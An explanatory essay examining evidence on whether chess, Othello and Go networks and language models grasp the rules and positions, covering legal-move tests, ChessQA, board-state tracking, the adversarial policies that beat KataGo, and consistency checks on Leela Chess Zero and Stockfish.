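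I don't think this weakens the argument from illegal moves nearly as much. A master who can't remember a random board after five seconds can still look at it and see which moves are legal. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023), cited by Pleiss and colleagues, reports an experiment in which experts and novices had to detect double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time, whether the display used the usual piece symbols or unfamiliar letters, although the letters slowed them down.

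But the experiment changed the notation, not the kind of position, and the players could see the pieces. A closer comparison would give people the scattered positions as FENs, with no board and no time limit. I expect strong players would make some illegal moves under those conditions, though probably not in half the positions.

### A network with a known training set

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which positions commercial language models were trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this problem by training their own 270-million-parameter network on 525 million positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the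 same colour. Such positions can occur when pawns promote.

The network chooses from 1,968 conceivable moves, and nothing prevents it from picking an illegal one.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
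| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| King, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always moves queens correctly on boards with three per side, where a network that had learned only the patterns of boards with one per side would have trouble. Mészáros and colleagues call this compositional generalisation, meaning that the network has learned rules separately and can combine them in new ways.

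The puzzles are the best evidence that move quality can also carry over to unfamiliar positions. Each puzzle has only one good move at every step (unless several moves give checkmate), so agreement with Stockfish means much the same in both sets. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the difference between 70.5% and 67.7% could be chance. In the other groups, several moves may be equally good, as is often the case when a player has three queens and many ways to win, so a player can differ from Stockfish without making a mistake.

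On the boards full of knights and rooks, the network could still apply most of the rules but showed no skill in choosing moves. It made a legal move 90% of the time, but its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. A typical board of this kind has around 70 legal moves, by a rough estimate, so a random legal move would be among the ten best about as often.

These results look much better than those of the language models, but the two studies test different things. Most of the language models' errors on scattered boards came when they were in check. The specialised network seldom faced this, because nobody can be in check in a starting position and a lone king can't give check. However, all four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles exposed its king by moving a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to shield the king. It handled the other 338 positions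 with a pinned piece correctly. Running this network on the scattered positions would make the comparison much more direct.

### Chess960 and Horde

Chess960, also called Fischer Random Chess, shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. Black's arrangement mirrors White's, the king starts between the rooks, and the bishops start on squares of opposite colours. This gives 960 starting positions, including the normal one. The rules are otherwise almost unchanged, but memorised openings help little.

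The network of Mészáros and colleagues still tended to play its usual opening moves, advancing the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 new starting positions. Stockfish did so in 267 and varied its first move much more. The same tendency might also explain some of the network's illegal moves in these positions. For example, it may try to move a knight from its normal starting square when another piece occupies that square. The published results don't break these errors down, so this is a guess.

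In full games against five weakened levels of Stockfish, the network scored 61% at normal chess and 36% at Chess960, a drop of nearly 200 rating points. Missing opening knowledge can't fully explain the drop, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games. The positions that followed must still have been unusual enough to make the network play worse. Its moves remained legal 99.4% of the time.

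On Lichess, the network's rating did not drop. It was 1550 at fast normal chess and 1571 at Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and lose that advantage in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches equally well in both games. That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Lichess rates the two games separately, the opponents were different, and the network played only 100 games of each. It scored 30% at Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which by the Elo formula would suggest a rating near 1900 rather than 1571. The opponents were probably a mixture of very strong and quite weak players.

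Ruoss and colleagues got the opposite result with a smaller version of their imitation network, which had nine million parameters. It was rated 2054 at normal fast chess but only 1539 at Chess960, where it played other programs. They concluded that the change was too much for their networks. These ratings also come from separate pools, so the gap of 515 points is only a rough guide to how much worse the network played. The drop against the same levels of Stockfish is better evidence, and it shows a moderate loss of strength. (Whether a network's internal state still carries familiar concepts on Chess960 boards is a separate question.)

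Horde changes the game more drastically. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network scored 15% against weakened versions of an engine that supports Horde, a lower score than any of them got. The published table of results shows it winning 45 of its 250 games as Black. The paper's text gives 76, which is its total for both colours. Mészáros and colleagues say it had learned that capturing pieces is an advantage. That habit comes from ordinary chess and also suits Black's goal in Horde, so the wins don't show that the network worked out the new aim.

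### What a small puzzle solver shows

Developers often test chess-trained language models on puzzles, but familiarity can produce high scores even when none of the test positions appeared in training. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a very small language model, KinGPT, only on positions and their best moves. Tang compared it with ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger that had learned from games, puzzles, commentary and chess websites. The test used 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves, which contain 600 positions to solve.

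| Model | Parameters | Chess training | Correct moves | Legal moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KinGPT, puzzles and engine games | 25 million | 13.4 million positions | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| KinGPT, puzzles only | 25 million | 13.3 million positions | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 25 million | 54,681 positions | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | games, puzzles and text | 27.9% | 83.7% |

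KinGPT can only output a move, so a high puzzle score doesn't require broader abilities such as discussing chess. Its training puzzles came from the same Lichess collection as the test, though Tang removed any position that appeared in both. ChessGPT had to learn many other things. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how closely the training matched the test than of which model knows more chess.

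C1-4B is a fairer comparison in this respect, because its developers also trained it on Lichess puzzles. It has four billion parameters and writes out some reasoning before it moves. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1-4B 53.6%. The two models attempted different random samples, but the 17-point gap is too large for that alone to explain. C1-4B's written reasoning evidently did not make up for whatever advantage KinGPT gained from its training.

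Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains such scores. The results are compatible with that, but they don't rule out that KinGPT learned something general about checkmate. If its score on the sample holds for the rest of the collection, it can solve thousands of puzzles whose exact positions it had never seen. Tang describes it as unable to generalise beyond puzzles, but he reports no games or unusual positions that would test this.

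The version trained on engine games failed almost completely, but that doesn't settle the matter. It had 244 times fewer positions than the version trained on puzzles, and its training repeated each of them about 12 times as often. Those conditions favour memorising positions without learning the rules, and 72% of its answers were illegal. The network of Mészáros and colleagues learned from hundreds of millions of game positions and matched Stockfish on 70.5% of ordinary puzzles, so positions from games can evidently teach a network to solve puzzles if there are enough of them.

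The way a test is run can also raise a puzzle score. Allowing ten attempts per position raised ChessGPT-Base's score from 27.9% to 58.7%. RedPajama, the general model that ChessGPT was built from, rose from 1.2% to 21.2% when it had up to ten attempts and a program checked each one, listing the legal moves after a mistake. Ten different moves picked at random from a list of 30 would include the one correct move a third of the time, so RedPajama's improvement is not evidence of chess skill.

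Testers would learn more about KinGPT from pairs of positions that differ by one piece, like the pair with the trapped rook. For example, they could take a position where KinGPT finds checkmate, add a defender that can capture the attacking piece, and see whether KinGPT still plays the same move.

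## Questions about the rules, the board and the position

A move draws on several abilities at once, so a good or bad one doesn't tell a tester which of them the player has. A language model might answer 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 with Nc6, a perfectly good move, only because that reply follows those moves in countless game records. It wouldn't need to know where any piece stands. A bad move can also follow a correct reading of the board, as in this puzzle with Black to move:

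`3r1q1k/p2nNpp1/1p2p2p/8/nPP4Q/P4N2/5PPP/3R2K1 b - - 3 24`

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) prints GPT-5's answer to a puzzle in which Black's best move is knight from d7 to f6. The move blocks the diagonal between White's queen on h4 and White's knight on e7, so Black's queen can capture the unprotected knight. GPT-5 listed the pieces correctly, apart from a muddled entry for the black king. It rejected the knight move on the grounds that White would exchange rooks on d8 and later capture Black's queen there, but the black knight on f6 stops White's queen from reaching d8. GPT-5 advanced the g-pawn instead, and the line it gave in support lets White force checkmate.

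GPT-5 had the current board right but was wrong about the board a few moves later. No one could have known that from the pawn move alone. Separate questions about the rules, the pieces and the evaluation make such a mistake easier to locate.

### Five kinds of question

ChessQA is a set of 3,500 questions in five categories. Each question gives a position as a FEN, and the model may reason at length before writing its answer on a final line. The table shows one standard question from each category, applied to the position above. Moves are in coordinate notation, so d7f6 is the knight move from d7 to f6.

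| Category | Questions | Sample question | Answer | Where the answers come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | 1,100 | Find all legal moves for the piece on d7 | d7b8, d7c5, d7e5, d7f6 | a program that applies the rules |
| Motifs (tactical patterns) | 600 | Identify all absolute pins | h4>h6>h8 | a program that searches for the pattern |
| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the best move | d7f6 | Lichess puzzle solutions |
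| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose the closest evaluation: −400, −200, 0, 200 or 400 | one of the five numbers | Stockfish analysis stored by Lichess |
| Semantic | 400 | Black plays d7f6. Which of four comments fits best? | a letter from A to D | comments by human annotators |

The answer to the motif question means that the queen on h4 pins the pawn on h6 to the king on h8.

The final line has to match the stored answer completely, so a model that finds 29 of 30 legal moves gets no credit. The stored answers depend on how Wen and colleagues programmed each definition. Their prompt describes a pinned piece as one that cannot move, but their program counts any piece that stands alone between its king and an enemy queen, rook or bishop. The pawn on h6 is counted, although it can legally advance to h5 and still shield the king. A model that took the prompt literally would leave the pawn out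 and get no credit. In the semantic category, a language model decided which human comments were true and specific enough to keep, so the answer key may also contain that model's errors.

### Scores and the order of learning

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 scored 79.3% with reasoning and 44.0% without. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.1's score by 16.8 points to 56.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 10.1 points to 51.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43% with reasoning, and Llama 4 Scout, which has no reasoning mode, scored 9%.

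The scores differ just as much between categories. With reasoning, GPT-5 got 97% of the structural questions right but only 40% of those on position judgment. Short Tactics had the lowest average score over all the runs, 17.4%. GPT-5 must have scored at least 55% in that category to reach its overall score, even if it answered every motif and semantic question correctly.

Wen and colleagues say the five categories follow the order in which people learn chess: rules, patterns, calculation, judgment and finally explanation. The models' scores only partly match that order. Structural questions, the first category, were the easiest, but the average model did worst on tactics, the third, and the researchers describe semantic questions, the last, as relatively easy.

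I wouldn't read much into either the match or the mismatch. Guessing scores 25% on the semantic questions and 20% on position judgment, but only about 3% when a model has to find the right move among 30 legal ones. Easier puzzles or wider spacing between the five evaluations could also have changed the ranking. The researchers tested no people, so we don't know whether a learner's scores would follow the intended order.

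GPT-5 scored 40% on position judgment, which suggests a larger problem than uncertainty about the size of an advantage. Even a strong player might struggle to tell a two-pawn advantage from a four-pawn one, but a player who always recognised level positions, always knew which side was better, and guessed only the size of the advantage would score 60%.

GPT-5 also misread some positions. In one, a white knight stands on g6, but GPT-5 placed it on f6 and described an attack that didn't exist. To find out how much such errors lowered scores, Wen and colleagues gave two weaker models a list of the pieces and their squares along with the FEN. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.1% to 31.0%. In one set of 100 questions, the correct answer is this list, so if the models were given it for those questions too, copying could explain up to 2.9 points of each gain.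 The rest of the gain suggests that misreading the FEN caused a fair share of these models' mistakes.

### Working out the board from the moves

A FEN at least states where every piece stands. In *board-state tracking*, a model gets only the moves and has to work out the position. Take these six:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`

| Move | Piece | Leaves | Arrives on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e2e4 | white pawn | e2 | e4 |
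| e7e5 | black pawn | e7 | e5 |
| g1f3 | white knight | g1 | f3 |
| b8c6 | black knight | b8 | c6 |
| d2d4 | white pawn | d2 | d4 |
| h7h6 | black pawn | h7 | h6 |

Everything else is still on its starting square, which gives this position:

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4`

Now suppose White's next move starts from f1, where a bishop has stood since the beginning of the game. White's pawn on g2 blocks one diagonal. The e2 pawn has moved and opened the other, so the bishop can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6.

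In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues turned this exercise into a test for language models. They gave a model the moves so far and a starting square, then took its most probable next square as the answer. Suppose the starting square was f1, with a bishop on it. If the model answered g1, it had probably lost track of which piece was on f1, because a bishop can't move sideways. If it answered g2, it had probably lost track of the pawn blocking that square.

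"Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking" describes a small network with GPT-2's design, trained only on the moves of up to 200,000 games. The network was tested on 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 half-moves into a game. After training on all 200,000 games, it chose a legal destination square 97.7% of the time but matched the human player's move only 52.0% of the time. Choosing a legal square at random would have matched 19.6% of the time. The gap between 97.7% and 52.0% mostly reflects the difficulty of guessing which of several legal squares a person chose, so it is weak evidence about whether the network tracks the board.

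Toshniwal and colleagues also sorted the illegal answers by their likely cause:

| Training games | Piece cannot move that way | Another piece is in the way | King is left in check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

With enough games, the small network almost stopped confusing one type of piece with another. The other two errors declined more slowly, presumably because avoiding them depends on the positions of several pieces at once. Of the 12 errors in the bottom right corner, eight came from the 53 positions in which the king was already in check. Pleiss and colleagues later found the same weakness in GPT-5 on scattered boards.

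The share of the network's answers that were legal fell to 91.9% when the prompt named a piece other than the one the human player moved next. Many of those pieces had no useful move, and the real games the network was trained on contain few pointless moves. The network may therefore have learned some of the rules only as habits of human play. But kings also made up 32% of these prompts, compared with 13% of the original ones, and king moves are more likely to be illegal because they would put the king in check.

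### Networks trained to report the position

The network in that experiment learned about the board only as a by-product of predicting moves. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to report the position directly. After every move, a network fills in 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the rest of the FEN, including its two move counters. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 are correct.

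The training data came from ten million Lichess games. Walker and Lyons tested the networks on 10,000 other human games and on 10,000 games of random legal moves, which follow the same rules but reach very different positions. The random games were much longer, so Walker and Lyons also made a version of that set cut to the lengths of the human games.

The study compared a transformer with three recurrent networks: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A transformer can use every earlier move each time it answers, while a recurrent network has a fixed-size memory that it updates after each move. Earlier research suggested that the right kind of update would help with this task. The smallest networks have about 3 million parameters and the largest 35 to 43 million.

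| Network | Human games, smallest size | Human games, largest size | Shortened random games, largest size | Full random games, largest size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 26.7% | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 41.2% | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 52.0% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.5% | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at small sizes. With about 8 million parameters, they scored at least 96.6% on human games, compared with the transformer's 74.4%. At the largest size they had no general advantage, and the transformer beat SLiCE on the shortened random games.

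The near-perfect results on human games don't come from replaying memorised sequences. When Walker and Lyons excluded every sequence of moves that also began a training game, the largest networks still scored at least 99.93%.

Most of the drop on the full random games seems to come from their length, since they average 328 half-moves and the human games average 69. Some of it also comes from miscounting moves rather than misplacing pieces, since either error makes an answer inexact. Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right 87.4% of the time but both move counters right only 65.9% of the time. Human games rarely reach such high move numbers, so the network had little opportunity to learn them.

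Of the five claims, encoding holds for these networks but competence does not. They can report a position almost perfectly, but nobody trained them to choose moves. During training they received the correct position after every move, so their success doesn't show whether a language model would work out the position without that help.

### Two routes to one position

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a network tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four variant in which players drop discs into seven columns, with room for 1,000 discs in each, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

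Something similar can happen in chess. White has the same legal moves after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 as after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6, although Black has moved a different knight. Checking whether White's next move is legal therefore can't distinguish the two positions. They can be distinguished on Black's next move, because after 3. d3 Black can play Nd4 only in the first game.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in the main tests.

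Their first measure, *sequence compression*, uses two sequences of moves that reach the same position. For example, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 put the pieces on the same squares. The researchers generate 30 continuations from the model after one sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts them all and 0 if it rejects any.

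The second measure, *sequence distinction*, uses sequences s₁ and s₂ that reach different positions. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂, such as 3. d3 Nd4 above. Let M be the shortest continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

recall = share of B that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂

precision = share of M that is legal after s₁ but not after s₂

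The random Connect Four program has a recall of zero, because it accepts the same continuations everywhere.

Vafa and colleagues applied both measures to two networks that Li and colleagues had trained for an earlier study to predict Othello moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One network had learned from championship games and the other from artificially generated ones. Vafa and colleagues also had each network play whole games while they replaced some of its moves with random legal ones.

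| Measure | Championship network | Synthetic network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

Without replacements, both networks look perfect. But Othello games last about 60 moves, so when each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 55% of games contain no replacements. The championship network therefore seems to have finished only about a quarter of the games with replacements legally. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network can make nearly perfect legal moves while its picture of the underlying state is incoherent.

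The compression score of zero probably exaggerates how incoherent the network is. With 40 moves left, 30 continuations contain 1,200 moves, and the network fails if it rejects any one of them. A network that independently accepted each move 99% of the time would almost never pass. Taking account of how a position was reached may also help a network predict championship play, because the opening can reveal something about the players and hence about their next moves.

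The test positions also matter because they came from randomly played games, which are unlike championship games. The championship network may track the board well in games like those it was trained on and poorly in others. The replacement experiment supports that reading, but it also shows that what the network learned about the rules does not carry over well to unusual games.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and argue, more favourably, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the models do learn the layout of the board. Their evidence comes from the models' internal features rather than from matching continuations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) again tests for legal moves, but by a much stricter standard. It counts a model as *sound* only if the model picks a legal move after every possible legal sequence,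 so a high average rate of legal moves isn't enough.

### Answering questions without knowing the board

A correct answer shows that a model can produce a fact about a position when asked, but the model may not rely on that fact when it chooses a move. GPT-5's 97% on structural questions is therefore good evidence that it encodes such facts, but not that it uses them when it plays. Researchers can test that use more directly by changing a network's internal state.

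A model may also have learned to answer one kind of question and little else. Programs generate most of the questions in ChessQA, and updates are planned as models improve. New positions stop a model from repeating memorised answers, but a developer could use the same programs to make millions of practice questions. A small network trained on them might list legal moves perfectly but be unable to answer any other question about the board, much as KinGPT can only output moves.

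Wen and colleagues changed the example answers in their prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score stayed the same and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 0.7 points, so these models weren't relying on the particular examples. But they did not change the questions. A harder test would ask for the same information in an unfamiliar way. For example, a tester could ask which black pieces can reach f6 instead of asking for the legal moves of the knight on d7.

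In some of the semantic questions, the wrong comments share chess terms with the right one or describe the same type of piece, which makes it harder to guess from the wording. The obvious control is to hide the position. If a model still chose the right comment just as often without the FEN, its score would not show whether it had read the board.

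## Hostile opponents and checks for contradiction

A rating averages over the opponents a player happened to meet, so it can hide a disastrous result against one of them. If a program scores 90% against each of 999 opponents and loses every game to the thousandth, its average only falls to 89.91%. Let S(π, σ) be the score that a player π can expect against an opponent σ. The worst case is then

worst(π) = the lowest value of S(π, σ) over all possible opponents σ

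A perfect player that took both colours equally often would never score below half. Nobody can calculate a program's worst-case score in a game as large as chess or Go, but any opponent that beats the program gives an upper limit on that score. If one opponent holds the program to 5%, its worst-case score is 5% or lower.

Ordinary opponents rarely find such weaknesses, because they are trying to play well, not to reach positions that one program misjudges. Randomly generated positions expose one only by chance. Researchers have therefore trained opponents to beat a specific program and searched for pairs of positions where a program's evaluations contradict each other.

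### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The best evidence about trained opponents comes from Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, which the opponent can capture by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program at the time, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's search picks the opponent's moves as if AlphaZero were playing them, but the adversary's search took them from KataGo's network.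 This required running KataGo on any position, but not access to the numbers inside its network.

The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned slowly if it had lost every game. When it won often enough, it moved on to later versions and then to versions that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while some stones that human players would have counted as dead were still on the board. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the corrected program, and it exposed a much more serious weakness.

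| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | New adversary's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none (corrected version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary's win rate at ten million simulations has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, but even at the low end of that range, the adversary wins more than half its games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

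### The encircled group

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. It then fills the empty points next to the ring until it can capture the whole ring at once. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur would find this defence almost every time. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring.

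By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 rating points. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Together, these results show that the adversary beats KataGo without being good at Go. A loss to a better Go program would be less surprising, since nobody expected KataGo to be perfect.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the plan from the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the plan against several other Go programs.

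So the weakness does not depend on a memorised sequence of moves that works against one copy of KataGo. But the trained adversary won only 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, possibly because its search kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing a ring.

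Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. First, they ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Second, they built a new Go program around a transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge groups by local patterns that fail on large rings.

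| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Wins for an adversary trained against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table won by capturing rings. Those that beat KataGo needed between 9% and 26% of the computing power used to train their targets. The transformer program had far less training than KataGo, so its 78% can't be used to compare the two designs fairly, but it does show that convolution is not the only cause of the weakness.

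The defences did make some attacks harder. A new adversary beat the arms-race version in 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The protection also seems to have weakened ordinary play somewhat, since the original KataGo beat this version in 66% of games with equal search, a lead of about 115 rating points.

One adversary used a different trick and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations. It gets KataGo to give up two stones where the natural reply is to capture one back, but that recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves it currently forbids.

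*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more promising network design that mixes convolution with transformer layers. The design cut the cyclic adversary's average probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. But that figure is for an existing adversary, and KataGo also learned to resist the original adversary before losing to a retrained one.

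Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested such methods in another two-player setting. The methods generally made the trained players harder to exploit, but a new opponent trained against each one still eventually won more than half the time.

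### Missing understanding or a single gap

These results refute the claim that KataGo can reliably tell whether a group is safe, a basic skill in Go, but they don't show that it understands nothing about the game, because its judgement in ordinary games is far better than any human's. The fault may also be narrow. When Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a nearly identical position in which one stone broke the ring, they found clear differences in only a few channels of one layer of the network.

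However, the repairs suggest that KataGo was missing more than one fact. To a person, all the rings pose the same problem and have the same solution. Training on many rings taught KataGo to handle those, but a ring of a different size, or with a different group inside, could still defeat it. A group of any shape is captured when it has no empty points next to it, and a player who had grasped this would not need to practise each shape separately. KataGo resembles the player in the king-and-pawn ending who has a separate rule for each column. It may also judge ordinary groups by patterns that usually go with safety.

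Optical illusions seem to offer a defence of KataGo. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look different because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. The lines still look different to people who know the trick, but we don't conclude that those people don't understand length. Someone can keep misperceiving a thing and still understand it, at least if they can check the impression and correct it.

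A person can measure the lines with a ruler, which doesn't depend on the eye's first impression. KataGo's closest equivalent is search, but it still lost 72% of games when it ran ten million simulations per move. One reason may be that the search favours moves the network rates as probable, so it can neglect the saving move.

The comparison with people is unfair to KataGo in other ways. Nobody has searched for a grandmaster's consistent mistakes by playing millions of games against a fixed copy of the grandmaster. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over some of its decisions and reliably get a substantially better result. That standard is useful for finding avoidable failures, but it ignores the many mistakes that people make and KataGo doesn't. A person who lost to the same trick three times would also probably become suspicious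 of it, whereas KataGo's network does not change between games. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from learning from earlier games rather than from a better initial understanding of the position.

### Evaluations that contradict each other

Consistency checks can expose individual evaluation errors that a lost game doesn't identify, even when no one knows the correct evaluation. The tester gives a program two positions that must have the same value and compares its answers. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way around the "oracle problem", the lack of a reliable source of correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies such checks to language models' evaluations of chess positions.

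Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish with four checks:

- *Position mirroring* exchanges the white and black pieces and reflects the board. The player to move has exactly the same chances as before.
- A *forced move* is the only legal move in a position. Playing it can't change the result that the player should expect.
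- A *recommended move* is the engine's own choice. If it really is the best move, playing it shouldn't change the expected result either.
- *Board transformations* rotate or reflect a position without pawns or castling rights, where directions on the board make no difference.

The first three checks used 400,000 positions from the middle of master-level games. For the fourth, the researchers generated 200,000 positions with eight pieces each and took the largest disagreement across seven rotations and reflections. For each position tested, Leela ran 400 simulations and Stockfish searched about 81,000 positions, which made the two engines equally strong in a match.

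Evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a disagreement of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

| Check | Leela, over 0.25 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.25 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position mirroring | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Forced move | 0.05% | 0.01% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 0.03% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
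| Board transformations | 0.6% | 0.09% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Large disagreements are rare for Leela, but they still occur in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning once a win is likely enough, while Leela does so only after finding a forced checkmate. This difference exaggerates Stockfish's disagreements, so its higher rates don't show that it is less consistent.

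Leela's low contradiction rate on mirrored positions may reveal little about what its network has learned, because the software turns the board so that the network always receives it from the side of the player to move. This makes a position and its mirror image almost the same input.

### A recommended move that loses

In one position from a master-level game, with Black to move, Leela recommends putting a rook on e8 and estimates Black's chance of winning at 68%. After that move, its estimate drops to 0%, because White can now force checkmate.

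To put this on the scale in the table, let q be the evaluation and d the chance of a draw. Leela calculates the chance of winning as

win = ½ × (q + 1 − d)

Before the move, 0.68 = ½ × (q + 1 − d), so q = 0.36 + d. Even if Leela saw no chance of a draw, its evaluation for Black was 0.36. After the move, 0 = ½ × (q + 1 − d), so q = d − 1. If Leela again saw no chance of a draw, the evaluation for Black was now −1. The two evaluations then differ by 1.36, although they should be equal. (Leela actually reports the second one from White's side, as +1, so the researchers reverse its sign before comparing.)

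The contradiction alone shows only that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, but the checkmate shows that the first one was. Leela's search had missed White's reply, and after the rook move it started one move closer to that reply. An engine may fail this check, or the one with forced moves, only because it hasn't searched far enough ahead. Mirroring is a stricter test in that respect, because neither version is closer to the end of the game than the other.

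More search reduces the contradictions. On recommended moves, Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions with a single simulation, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. Search had a similar effect on a version of Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation. This version was more consistent than the one with a neural network when it could search 4.1 million positions, but not when both searched 81,000.

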